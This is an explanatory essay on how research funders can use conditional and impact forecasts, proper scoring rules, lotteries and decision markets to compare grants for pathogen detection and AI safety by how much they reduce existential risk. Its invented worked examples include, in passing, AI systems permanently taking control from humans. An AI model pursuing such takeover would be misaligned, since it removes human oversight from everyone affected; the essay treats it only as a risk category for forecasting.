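# Forecasting which research investment reduces risk more: conditional and long-range forecasts

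## What a conditional forecast of research effectiveness is

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome if another event happens, such as the chance of a poor harvest if the spring is dry. Research funders can use these forecasts to compare grants. The assumed event is the grant, and the outcome is whatever the research is meant to prevent or bring about, often many years later.

Suppose a funder has 10 million dollars for research area A or research area B, and wants to know which would do more to lower the risk of human extinction. Area A might be the early detection of new pathogens and area B the safety of AI systems. The 10 million is a funding increment, meaning a stated extra sum on top of what the area already receives. For area A the funder is after this quantity, the risk reduction:

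> risk reduction from A = P(extinction by 2100 without the increment) − P(extinction by 2100 with the increment spent on A)

P stands for probability. The probability without the increment is the baseline, the forecast if the funder withholds the money and everyone else responds as they would. Another donor might step in, so part of the work might happen anyway. Subtracting the baseline leaves that part out.

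The funder also needs to calculate how much funding area B would reduce the risk. The size of the danger each area addresses cannot settle the choice, because pathogens could account for most of the risk of extinction while more money for detecting them reduced it very little. Suppose the baseline is 5 percent, and the probability falls to 4.999 percent with the money in A and to 4.9995 percent with the money in B. The reductions are then 0.001 and 0.0005 percentage points, or ten and five chances in a million. If the funder only wants to rank the two areas, the baseline cancels out, provided that forecasters use the same one for both and do not assume, say, 5 percent for A and 4 percent for B. The funder still needs both differences to see that A does twice as much as B, and to judge whether either is worth 10 million dollars.

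Most published forecasts give only the baseline. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review attempts to date the arrival of AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level. They report that decision makers underuse forecasts, partly because forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes. An official who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance still does not know whether any action would change that chance. They propose asking conditional questions, such as how the projected path would change under a different investment strategy. They cite no study for the claim about underuse, so it is best read as a judgement. Whether or not they are right about underuse, a baseline of 5 percent does not help a funder choose between A and B. A funder who picks A has already made a rough forecast, and writing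 it down lets other people check it.

### Forecasts, resolution and scoring

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. The forecast resolves when someone determines, by criteria fixed in advance, whether the event happened. The forecaster can then receive a score. The most common score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question.

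The error is squared so that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70 percent chance. If she reports 0.7, her penalty will be 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.9 to sound confident, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, someone who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so she could lower her expected penalty by exaggerating.

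Statisticians call a formula a proper scoring rule if forecasters expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier, writing in 1950, as the first to look for a rule under which forecasters could not improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. They also describe the logarithmic score, another proper rule. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the penalty is infinite if a forecaster gave zero probability to an event that then occurs. The choice of rule matters because different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, add that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters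 faced exactly the same set of situations, since some questions are easier than others.

A single score carries little information, so researchers average over many questions. With long records, they can identify superforecasters, people whose forecasts on short-range questions have been unusually accurate. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which systematic tracking identified people and methods that did much better than the baselines.

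Elicitation is any structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people or AI systems. For example, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public for ordinary forecasts about the US economy and for forecasts conditional on rapid AI progress. AI systems can also answer conditional questions, but skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to them. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

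In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as one dollar, if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the probability near 30 percent. A market can also handle a conditional question if the operator refunds all trades when the condition isn't met. In both cases, the event must be observable so that the operator knows whom to pay.

### State forecasts and impact forecasts

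Forecasters have mostly practised on a different kind of question from the funder's. David Rhys Bernard, then a doctoral student in economics, distinguished state forecasts from impact forecasts in a request for a small grant, Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*. A state forecast predicts how the world will be, whatever the cause. An impact forecast predicts the difference an action makes, which is the outcome with the action minus the outcome without it. An answer to "Will humans exist in 2100?" is a state forecast, while a prediction of the risk reduction from area A is an impact forecast.

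Subtracting one conditional forecast from another gives the impact of a grant only if the grant is the only difference between the two cases. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses standard notation to distinguish three probabilities. P(Y) is the probability of an outcome Y. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens to occur. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when someone intervenes to make X occur. The risk-reduction formula requires P(Y | do(X)). A forecaster who hears that area A received an extra 10 million dollars may infer that the danger had become more alarming, and that inference would affect the answer to a plain conditional question.

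Bernard's project shows one way to score impact forecasts. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people by lot to receive a treatment or not, and the difference between the groups estimates its effect. Bernard chose seven trials whose results after five to ten years were about to come in. He showed forecasters only the early results, typically from year two, and asked them to predict the later ones. A forecast of a ten-year effect therefore covered about eight years but resolved within months.

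In his 2023 Manifund report on the finished project, Bernard wrote that almost all earlier forecasting research had dealt with state forecasts. That is less true now. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts, including forecasts of treatment effects, about 100 projects posted on one prediction platform between 2020 and 2024. Otis came even closer to the choice between A and B. He collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts on seven large trials and tested whether crowds of them could tell which of two policies had the larger effect. All of these studies had a comparison group and results within a few years, but a funder worried about extinction has neither.

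### Why the task is hard

Only one of the two outcomes can ever be observed. If the funder pays for area A, nobody can see how the century would have gone had the money not been spent. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a computer game in which civilisations compete over several hundred turns. They save a game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, let the altered game run on, and score forecasts against what happens in it. They present these experiments as demonstrations, and the game has fixed rules and scripted opponents. Still, the procedure shows that a full test of an impact forecast would require rerunning the world from the same starting point with only the funding decision changed.

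The outcome also lies decades away. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, 2020), which concerns social programmes, identifies the long delay before outcomes are observed as the key difficulty in estimating long-term effects. Forecasters can learn from their errors when questions resolve every few months, but they must wait decades for that feedback on a forecast about 2100. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration, meaning that events given a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten, may not carry over from short-range, sharply worded questions to long-range, vague ones. Accuracy fell with distance even in the strategy game Freeciv, where the average Brier score of nine AI models rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns ahead, slightly worse than answering 0.5 every time. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and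 Bayesian updating* argues that if uncertainty grows faster than impact as the horizon lengthens, a smaller but surer benefit may be the better choice.

If extinction happens, nobody is left to score the forecast, so proper scoring rules no longer give forecasters an incentive to report what they believe. Scores arrive only if humanity survives, so the outcome y is always 0 when anyone computes the penalty, and the penalty for a forecast probability p is p². A forecaster who believes the risk is 5 percent then does best by reporting zero. Prediction markets have the same defect, because a contract that pays out on extinction is worth nothing to its holder.

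The effect is also very small. In the invented example, area A lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. If one forecaster puts the baseline at 1 percent and another at 6 percent, their disagreement is five thousand times as large as the effect the funder wants to measure. Even if the forecasts could be resolved, scoring them would hardly help, because a forecaster who missed the grant's effect entirely would lose, on average, only (0.00001)², or one ten-billionth of a point. If it were possible to experiment on whole worlds with a true baseline of 5 percent, an experimenter would need roughly 950 million with the grant and as many without it before the effect was as large as one standard error, the typical chance variation in the measured difference. Support for a forecast of such a small effect therefore has to come mostly from reasoning about how the research would work.

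People mean different things by "effective". One reviewer may mean good papers for the money and another a lower chance of extinction. Even people who agree that they mean disaster may have different disasters in mind, and wording can change their answers a lot. In an expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a civilisation-scale catastrophe from the existential endpoints that may accompany or follow it, and allows that such an endpoint might also arrive without the catastrophe, for example through a gradual and permanent loss of human control. A grant can change one of these probabilities without changing the other. Research on how survivors could rebuild farming after a global collapse would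 not make the collapse less likely, but it could lower the chance of extinction.

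## Agreeing on what effectiveness means

Before asking for a forecast, the funder has to specify the outcome, the deadline, the amount of money and several other details, because each can change which area ranks higher. The examples below still compare area A (pathogen detection) with area B (AI safety), but the invented numbers vary between examples.

### The outcome and the deadline

The bad outcome could be extinction. It could be existential catastrophe, which also covers any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Or it could be a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of people. Suppose that 10 million dollars would lower the probability of each by 2100 by these amounts, in percentage points:

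| Outcome | Money in A | Money in B |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe killing at least 10 percent of people | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| Extinction | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.0011 | 0.002 |

A leads by a factor of 25 on the 10 percent catastrophe, because early detection would mostly stop pandemics that leave many survivors. A also leads on extinction. B leads on existential catastrophe, because AI systems could permanently take control from humans without killing them, and only the last row includes that outcome.

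Evidence can fill in the table, but funders must choose a row based on their values. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad retells Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99 percent of people with a war that kills everyone. Survivors of the first war could, and probably would, rebuild civilisation. A funder who cares only about people now alive will find the two wars almost equally bad, while one who also counts later generations will find the second far worse.

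Modellers sometimes narrow the outcome for convenience. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) explicitly treats every existential risk as a risk of extinction, partly because other catastrophes complicate the mathematics. In the table above, the same simplification would leave out three quarters of B's benefit and rank A first.

The deadline can also reverse a ranking. If A pays for a detection network that works from 2030 and is obsolete by 2050, while B trains people whose best work comes after 2045, then A reduces risk more by 2045, but B may reduce it more by 2100. With a fixed deadline, delaying a disaster past that date counts as preventing it. A grant that postpones a disaster from 2095 to 2105 gets full credit under a 2100 deadline but none under a 2110 deadline.

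### Absolute and relative reductions

Say that A would remove 10 percent of a 0.1 percent risk of extinction from pathogens, and B would remove 1 percent of a 5 percent risk from AI:

> A: 10% × 0.1% = 0.01 percentage points
>
> B: 1% × 5% = 0.05 percentage points

A's risk reduction is ten times B's in relative terms, but B's is five times A's in absolute terms. The funder needs the absolute figure because it is the change in the chance that the disaster happens. A's 10 percent looks large only because it applies to a small risk. The conflict disappears when both reductions are measured against the combined risk of about 5.1 percent, of which A removes roughly 0.2 percent and B roughly 1 percent.

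Relative figures are still useful in elicitation. Two forecasters may agree that B would remove 1 percent of the risk from AI but disagree about whether that risk is 5 percent or 0.5 percent. If it is 0.5 percent, B would reduce the risk by 0.005 percentage points, which is less than A would. A relative forecast is therefore incomplete without the baseline risk.

The difference is easy to miss in ordinary language. As Thorstad points out, "a 20 percent reduction" can mean a fall from 10 to 8 percent or from 30 to 10 percent. Even careful estimators can confuse the two. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Nuño Sempere, a researcher who has tested several ways of estimating the value of projects, made a quick estimate for GovAI, a centre for research on AI governance. He assumed a 12 percent chance of human-level AI before 2030,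 a 30 percent chance that it would then be built in Britain, a 90 percent chance that the company DeepMind would be the builder, and a rise from 50 to 55 percent in the chance of a good result. Those inputs multiply to a risk reduction of 0.162 percentage points. He published 0.081, which is exactly the result if the last step is 5 percent of 50 percent instead of 5 percentage points. The factor of two matters little here, because replacing his single numbers with ranges raised the estimate to 0.52, but it would decide the ranking of two closely matched grants.

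### Danger in later centuries

Reducing this century's risk lowers total risk by less if later centuries are dangerous too. Thorstad separates period risk, the chance of catastrophe in one century, from cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a span of centuries. If every century carries the same period risk r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N.

If each of ten centuries carries a 20 percent risk, humanity survives all ten with probability 0.8^10, or 10.74 percent. If a programme cuts this century's risk to 19 percent and changes nothing later, the probability becomes 0.81 × 0.8^9, or 10.87 percent. The one-point cut this century therefore lowers total risk by only 0.13 points. In general, total risk falls by this century's reduction multiplied by the chance of surviving all the later centuries. If the risk in each later century is 1 percent, that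 chance is 91 percent, and the same cut lowers total risk by about 0.91 points.

If A and B both act only on this century, later danger shrinks their effects on total risk by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The order can change when one effect lasts. Suppose A cuts the risk by one percentage point this century, and B cuts it by 0.2 points in each of the ten centuries. At the end of this century, A looks five times as good. Over all ten centuries, B lowers total risk by 0.27 points and A by 0.13.

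Danger in later centuries also affects comparisons with work that helps people now. Thorstad reworked an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for an imagined 250-billion-dollar programme that lowers the biological risk of extinction by 1 percent in relative terms. They had assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and their most favourable model gave a cost of 0.125 to 5 dollars per life-year (one year of one person's life). When Thorstad added a total risk of 20 percent per century, the cost rose to between 50 and 200 dollars. When he also limited the programme's effect to the present century, it rose to between 250 and 1,000 dollars. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about 100 dollars. With a total risk of 1 percent per century instead, this last range falls to between 13 and 50 dollars, which again makes biosecurity more cost-effective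 than those charities.

So the comparison with global health depends on a guess about centuries that nobody can forecast. Even tiny risks add up over very long spans. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to him, restates his point with a risk of 0.001 percent per thousand years, which leaves about a 0.0045 percent chance of surviving a billion years. Many people who work on existential risk expect the danger, which they think is high now, to drop soon to a permanently low level, a view Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) offers it some indirect support by judging the risk from misaligned AI to be several orders of magnitude greater than that of extinction from all other causes. If that is right, and the danger from AI is settled one way or the other this century, later centuries would add little risk. Without such a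 drop, believing the risk is high weakens the case for reducing it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's related paper reports his finding that the case is stronger when the risk is lower.

### The next ten million dollars

A funder needs to know a field's marginal effect, which is how much the next sum would reduce risk, but the field's record shows only its average effect. Suppose each 10 million dollars spent so far has reduced risk by an average of 0.005 percentage points in A and 0.002 in B. If earlier donors have already funded A's best projects, the next 10 million might reduce risk by 0.001 points in A and 0.0015 in B.

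Evidence about averages is easier to find. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), which he wrote some years before posting it, Sempere guesses that the whole AI safety community has lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percent. Dividing the community's cost by that effect gives between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). To estimate the value of new money from this average, he argues that MATS, a selective training programme for AI safety researchers, probably does at least as well as the whole community.

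Readers of *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* argued over the same step. The survey asked people with experience in AI alignment to value one extra MATS graduate of typical quality. The median answer came to $125,000, which the survey's author rounded to $100,000. One commenter put the cost of adding a place at a quarter or a fifth of the rounded figure, which would make the programme a bargain. Another objected that the marginal graduate is worse than the typical one, and that other people have already paid for much of the preparation that applicants bring. The first commenter replied that mentors select by different criteria, so an extra place may bring in a new mentor rather than a weaker student. The survey can't settle this disagreement about the marginal graduate's quality because it asked only about a typical graduate.

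The size of the funding increment matters because some research needs a large minimum investment. If B needs a 30-million-dollar laboratory, 10 million may achieve nothing there, while 30 million would reduce risk more than the same sum spent on A. Timing also matters, because money spread over ten years does little against a danger that may arrive in five.

### Other funders and harmful side effects

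In his 2022 experiment, Sempere asked for the value of grants rather than projects, because some projects could have found money elsewhere. Accounting for other donors can reverse a ranking twice. Suppose project A would lower risk by 0.002 percentage points and project B by 0.0006, and that without a grant, another donor would fund A with a probability of 80 percent and B with a probability of 10 percent. A grant to A then lowers risk by 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0004 points and a grant to B by 0.9 × 0.0006 = 0.00054, so B ranks higher. But funding A probably frees the other donor's money. If that donor would spend it on work worth 0.0005 points, the grant to A gains another 0.8 × 0.0005 = 0.0004 points and the grant to B only 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00005. The totals are then 0.0008 for A and 0.00059 for B, so A ranks higher again.

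Nobody can know what other donors will do, and their plans change. Sempere notes that one new billionaire could fund all plausible technical AI safety research, which would make any estimate based on today's funding gaps obsolete.

Some research does harm as well as good, so the forecast has to cover its net effect. Sempere is unsure whether the AI safety community has had positive value. It may have encouraged people to build powerful AI by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become, and he cites the role that members of a closely related community played in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates a break-even point for science in general. Speeding up science by a year would also bring humanity into a more dangerous period sooner, adding a year of exposure. To lower extinction risk on balance, the speed-up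 would have to cut the annual risk by about 2 percent. A typical year of science lowers ordinary mortality risks by about 0.26 percent. If science reduced extinction risk at only that rate, a funder who counted only the benefits would wrongly conclude that speeding up science lowers extinction risk.

### The microdoom

Once the funder has chosen absolute reduction in existential risk as the measure, a small unit helps. Nikola Jurkovic's 2023 post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses the microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. In the table near the start of this section, A averts 11 microdooms and B averts 20. A basis point is 100 microdooms, so Sempere's range for the AI safety community is $18,000 to $12.5 million per microdoom.

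Jurkovic used the unit to value careers, in three models that he called extremely naive. All start from 350 people working on AI safety:

- If growth to 10,000 people would remove 10 percentage points of risk in equal steps, each newcomer averts about 10 microdooms.
- If each newcomer adds less than the one before, and a workforce of 100,000 would remove 20 points, the next person averts 49.
- If the existing 350 people already remove 10 points between them, the mean is 286 each. The median is only 31, because this model gives a tenth of the people nine tenths of the impact.

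The first two models give marginal results and the third gives an average, so the results measure different things even though they use the same unit. A commenter also said that the models leave out the field's future growth, which would reduce how much one person contributes.

People who disagree wildly about how many humans could live in the future can still compare two grants in microdooms, since they need to agree only on the change in probability. But a microdoom count leaves out the cost, any catastrophe from which humanity recovers, and how good the future would be if humanity survived. The count also depends on the time span. Removing one percentage point of risk this century counts as 10,000 microdooms if the count stops in 2100, but about 1,340 if it covers the ten dangerous centuries in the calculation above.

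### Comparing research in pairs

Some evaluators have tried to avoid using an absolute unit by asking how many times as valuable one piece of research is as another. If the answers are consistent, they place every item on one scale. *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* traces this kind of question to Thurstone in 1927.

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) tested this on six researchers from the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They compared 15 works, from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two works at a time, and they entered the ratio of the works' values. The app selected pairs in a way that prevented circular rankings, such as X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. One paper was the reference,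 with a value of 1. Sempere calculated each work's value along every available chain of comparisons and took the geometric mean. If three chains made a work 60, 20 and 25 times as valuable as the reference, its value was the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, about 31.

The researchers ranked the works fairly similarly, but their ratios were inconsistent. One participant's chain of comparisons made a work 400 times as valuable as another, while his direct comparison of the same two gave 33. In another case, two ways of comparing the same pair of works gave ratios of 10 and 50,000. The range between the best and worst works also varied by researcher, from 5.1 to 12.6 orders of magnitude (powers of ten), with an average of 7.6. Each person had spent only an hour or two, and Sempere thought more time would have helped. Gavin Leech, whose range was the widest, defended it by multiplying the differences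 in readership, importance and originality between a wiki stub and an influential book.

Later that year Sempere had six researchers, most of them from the first exercise, value nine AI safety grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy. They used both the app and a tree in which they compared grants with a reference grant, and reference grants with a year of one well-known researcher's work. In many cases the two methods gave 90 percent intervals that did not overlap for the same person and grant. After an hour of discussion and new estimates, the participants mostly agreed with one another. Sempere took this as weak evidence of accuracy, since social pressure could also produce agreement. The test of agreement was also lenient, because one participant's interval for the top grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and would overlap with almost any other estimate.

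### Disagreements about facts, values and words

In a comment on the first exercise, Leech suggested that large disagreements come either from some crucial fact, such as how many buyers of a famous book read it, or from different values. Sharing information can resolve disagreements about facts, but it should leave those about values unresolved. If people who disagree because of their values come to agree anyway, someone has probably deferred to the others.

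A third source of disagreement is ambiguity. In the AI grantmaking survey, the median answers implied that a 5-percentage-point improvement in US AI policy was worth about as much as 32.5 good makers of explanatory videos. One commenter found this absurdly low for a government with a $6 trillion budget. Another thought the videos might well achieve more, because the government's competence was close to zero and a 5 percent improvement on that would be easy to achieve. The second commenter had read an absolute change as a relative one, and was less sure after seeing the survey's definition.

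Facts and values are easier to separate if forecasters supply a probability for each outcome and the funder supplies the weights. For the first table, suppose an existential catastrophe is w times as bad as a catastrophe that kills 10 percent of people, on top of any such deaths it involves. A is then worth 0.02 + 0.0011w and B is worth 0.0008 + 0.002w, which are equal when w is about 21. Funders who accept every forecast in the table should still choose A if their w is lower than that and B if it is higher.

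A ratio is enough to rank A and B, so ranking them doesn't require an absolute unit. Sempere suggests, crediting a colleague, that ratios may stay stable when people change their minds about the unit. That holds if the change multiplies everything by the same factor, for instance if the future is twice as large as everyone thought. It fails if the outcome changes. In the same table, A is worth 25 times as much as B on the 10 percent catastrophe, twice as much on extinction, and about half as much on existential catastrophe. Ratios also don't work when a grant may do harm, which is why Sempere's method of averaging failed, and they can't show whether either area is worth 10 million dollars. He ended up preferring relative estimates for smaller decisions, and explicit estimates of the path from a grant to lower risk for important ones.

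### A specification sheet

A funder can put these choices on one sheet and give every forecaster the same copy. For the choice between A and B it might look like this:

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options | A: research on the early detection of new pathogens. B: research on the safety of AI systems. |
| Funding increment | 10 million dollars for one area, on top of whatever it would otherwise receive. |
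| Timing | Three equal payments, in 2027, 2028 and 2029. |
| Main outcome | Existential catastrophe from any cause. |
| Other outcomes, forecast separately | Extinction; a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of people within five years. |
| Deadline | 31 December 2100. |
| Measure and unit | Absolute reduction in probability, in microdooms. Forecasters also state their baseline. |
| Marginal or average | Marginal: the effect of this increment, whatever the field has achieved so far. |
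| Baseline | The funder keeps the money, and everyone else responds as they would. |
| Other funders | Forecasters give the probability that another donor would pay for the same work, and count what that donor would do with any money set free. |
| Side effects | Forecasters subtract harms, including faster progress towards dangerous AI or pathogens. The answer may be negative. |
| After 2100 | Outside the main forecast. Forecasters state separately whether the effect would last. |
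| Weights on the outcomes | The funder sets them, and forecasters do not apply their own. |

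## Writing questions that measure what the funding causes

Funders respond to many of the same facts that determine the danger of an existential catastrophe. If a funder who has filled in the specification sheet asks how likely a catastrophe is if area B receives the 10 million dollars and how likely it is if area B does not, the difference between the answers can therefore be far from the effect of the money.

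### When honest answers give the wrong difference

Suppose the world is in one of two equally likely states. Without funding, the risk is 2 percent in the safe state and 6 percent in the dangerous one. Funding lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points in either state. Forecasters don't know which state they are in, but funders have some idea. They fund the area with probability 0.8 in the safe state and 0.2 in the dangerous one, perhaps because a society that pays for safety research also takes other precautions.

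The safe state then accounts for 80 percent of the funded cases and 20 percent of the unfunded ones:

> P(catastrophe | funded) = 0.8 × 1.9% + 0.2 × 5.9% = 2.7%
>
> P(catastrophe | not funded) = 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.2%

Funding appears to reduce risk by 2.5 percentage points, 25 times its real effect. Suppose instead that funders respond to danger, funding the area with probability 0.2 in the safe state and 0.8 in the dangerous one. The forecasts become 5.1 percent with funding and 2.8 percent without it, so the same useful grant appears to increase risk by 2.3 percentage points.

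In both cases, the forecasters correctly answered the question the funder asked, and a proper scoring rule would reward their forecasts. But the forecasts don't isolate the effect of the funding, because the state of the world affects both the funding and the risk. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder.

A much weaker link between danger and funding could still mislead a funder. If funders had a 51.25 percent chance of backing the area in the safe state and a 48.75 percent chance in the dangerous one, the bias would be 0.1 points, as large as the real effect. For an effect of 0.001 points, like that of area A in the earlier example, chances of 50.0125 and 49.9875 percent would produce a bias as large as the effect. The bias can also differ between areas. If donors pay for pathogen detection after frightening outbreaks but for AI safety when that field looks healthy, plain conditional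 forecasts will understate the value of pathogen detection and overstate the value of AI safety.

### Wording the question as an intervention

The cheapest remedy is to describe the funding decision as the result of a lottery:

> On 15 January 2027 the funder will draw a number from 1 to 100. If the number is 50 or lower, area B receives 10 million dollars. Otherwise the funder keeps the money. What is the probability of existential catastrophe by 31 December 2100 in each case?

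The number drawn does not depend on how dangerous the world is, so both answers cover the same even mix of safe and dangerous states. In the worked example, the answers would be 3.9 and 4.0 percent, and the difference of 0.1 percentage points is the funding's true effect. If the lottery is imaginary, nobody can resolve the question as worded. Forecasters also have to ignore what they would normally infer about the world from a large grant, and the funder cannot check that they did.

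In another wording, the funder tells forecasters to assume that everything up to the moment of the decision is the same in both cases, including facts that nobody knows yet. Forecasters can stay unsure whether the world is safe or dangerous, as long as they don't assume it is safer in one case than in the other.

The question should fix the facts as of the date the funder decides. If it fixes them as of January 2026 but the funder decides in January 2027, a year of news can again affect both the decision and the danger. If it fixes them as of 2030, after the decision, it holds constant the researchers the grant has trained by then, which removes part of the grant's effect.

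Neither wording prevents misreading, so it helps to ask forecasters for their reasons. If a forecaster says that 10 million dollars would lower the risk by 2.5 points, the funder should ask how the money would do that. An answer such as "a world that funds this is probably more careful" shows that they answered the plain conditional question.

### Averaging over the common causes

The funder can also ask for separate forecasts in each state and combine them:

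> effect = Σ P(state) × [P(catastrophe | not funded, state) − P(catastrophe | funded, state)]

In the worked example, the forecasts are 2 and 1.9 percent in the safe state, and 6 and 5.9 percent in the dangerous one. The difference is 0.1 percentage points in each state, so the average difference is also 0.1 points. The average has to weight each state by its overall probability, here one half. Weighting the funded forecasts by each state's share of funded cases, and the unfunded forecasts by its share of unfunded cases, would reproduce the original error.

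This method works only if the list of common causes is complete. Suppose forecasters cannot condition on the true state, but a published index matches it 90 percent of the time. Funders still respond to the true state, backing the area with probability 0.8 when it is safe and 0.2 when it is dangerous. When the index reads "safe", the risk is about 2.0 percent with funding and 3.2 percent without it. When the index reads "dangerous", the risk is about 4.7 percent with funding and 5.9 percent without it. The average apparent benefit is 1.2 points, which is half the original error but still twelve times the real effect.

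The number of questions also doubles with each yes-or-no background fact. Ten facts produce 1,024 combinations, and each needs one forecast with funding and one without. No human panel would answer 2,048 questions carefully. AI systems could do it at little cost, but their answers would still depend on someone choosing the right ten facts. The list must also leave out anything the grant would change. If forecasters condition on how many people work in AI safety in 2035, their estimate of a training grant's effect excludes the benefit of adding people to the field.

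### Randomising real decisions

Allocating funding by a real lottery prevents every common cause of funding and extinction, including those nobody has thought of, from biasing the comparison between conditional forecasts for funded and unfunded worlds. The funder still cannot observe a single grant's effect on extinction, because only one outcome occurs.

A lottery sometimes funds the worse option. Suppose, as before, that funding A lowers the risk of extinction by ten chances in a million and funding B lowers it by five. A coin toss between them gives up 2.5 chances in a million on average, a quarter of what A would achieve. A lottery that gives B a 5 percent chance gives up only 0.25. A lottery between two applications that look equally good gives up almost no risk reduction on average.

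Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has suggested ways to leave even fewer decisions to chance. His *Decision Selection Bias* describes a decision maker who rolls two dice and, only if both show a one, tosses a coin to decide. Forecasters answer on the condition that the double one comes up. The funder chooses freely in 35 cases out of 36, but each forecast has only a 1 in 72 chance of counting, because the coin must also pick the option it covers.

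Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the proposals that an organisation would otherwise adopt, because cancelling a planned change usually costs less than making an unplanned one. A commenter asked whether forecasters would have to condition on the rejection being random. In the worked example they would. If the funders who favour the safe state reject 5 percent of their approved grants at random, the forecast for all unfunded cases falls only from 5.2 to 5.1 percent. Forecasters get the right answer by comparing the risk in the randomly rejected cases alone, which is 2.8 percent, with the risk where the funder approved and paid the grant, which is 2.7 percent.

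Hanson had in mind organisations whose decisions follow automatically from forecasts. Once the forecasts clearly favour a proposal, such an organisation will almost never reject it except at random, so the extra condition matters much less.

### Decision markets

Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use prediction markets to compare their options. His slides *Conditional Markets* show how, using simple contracts. One pays a dollar if the United States moves troops, and another pays a dollar if it moves troops and war follows. If the first costs 40 cents and the second 12 cents, traders put the chance of war after a troop movement at 12/40, or 30 percent. A second pair of contracts gives the chance of war if the troops stay, and the decision maker compares the two probabilities. Hanson later named the use of such markets in government "futarchy".

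Most operators use refunds instead. In an example from the blogger Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, someone who pays 12 cents for a conditional contract gets it back if the condition fails. A funder could open one market on the outcome if A gets the money and another on the outcome if B does, fund the area with the better price, and cancel all trades in the other market.

Traders in such a market have reason to estimate the plain conditional probability, so the price can mislead a funder in the same way as the forecasts of 2.7 and 5.2 percent. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, which Dynomight dates to 2015, makes this point with an imagined presidential election in which a society using futarchy makes the wrong choice. Dynomight made the same point in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, comparing conditional markets to observational studies, in which researchers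 watch who receives a treatment but cannot assign it.

Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* describes how Bolton Bailey, a reader of Dynomight's posts, turned one of the thought experiments into a real market. Coin A had a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always landed tails. After trading ended, the operator would flip the coin with the higher price, pay a dollar for heads and refund all trades on the other coin. A day before the close, the operator would reveal which kind of coin B was. Traders bid the early price of B far above that of A, even though A was more likely to land heads. They were right to do so, because they could lose almost nothing by overpaying for B. If B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse, the operator would flip A, and trades on B would be refunded.

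The prices did match the coins' real chances by the close, after the revelation. Dynomight then described a version in which they might not. Each day, the operator has a 1 in 30 chance of ending the market and a 1 in 30 chance of revealing coin B. Before any revelation, a contract on B is worth about 74 cents to a trader who expects B to have the higher price, and a contract on A is worth 60 cents. If the market ends at those prices, the operator flips B, which has only a 59 percent chance of heads.

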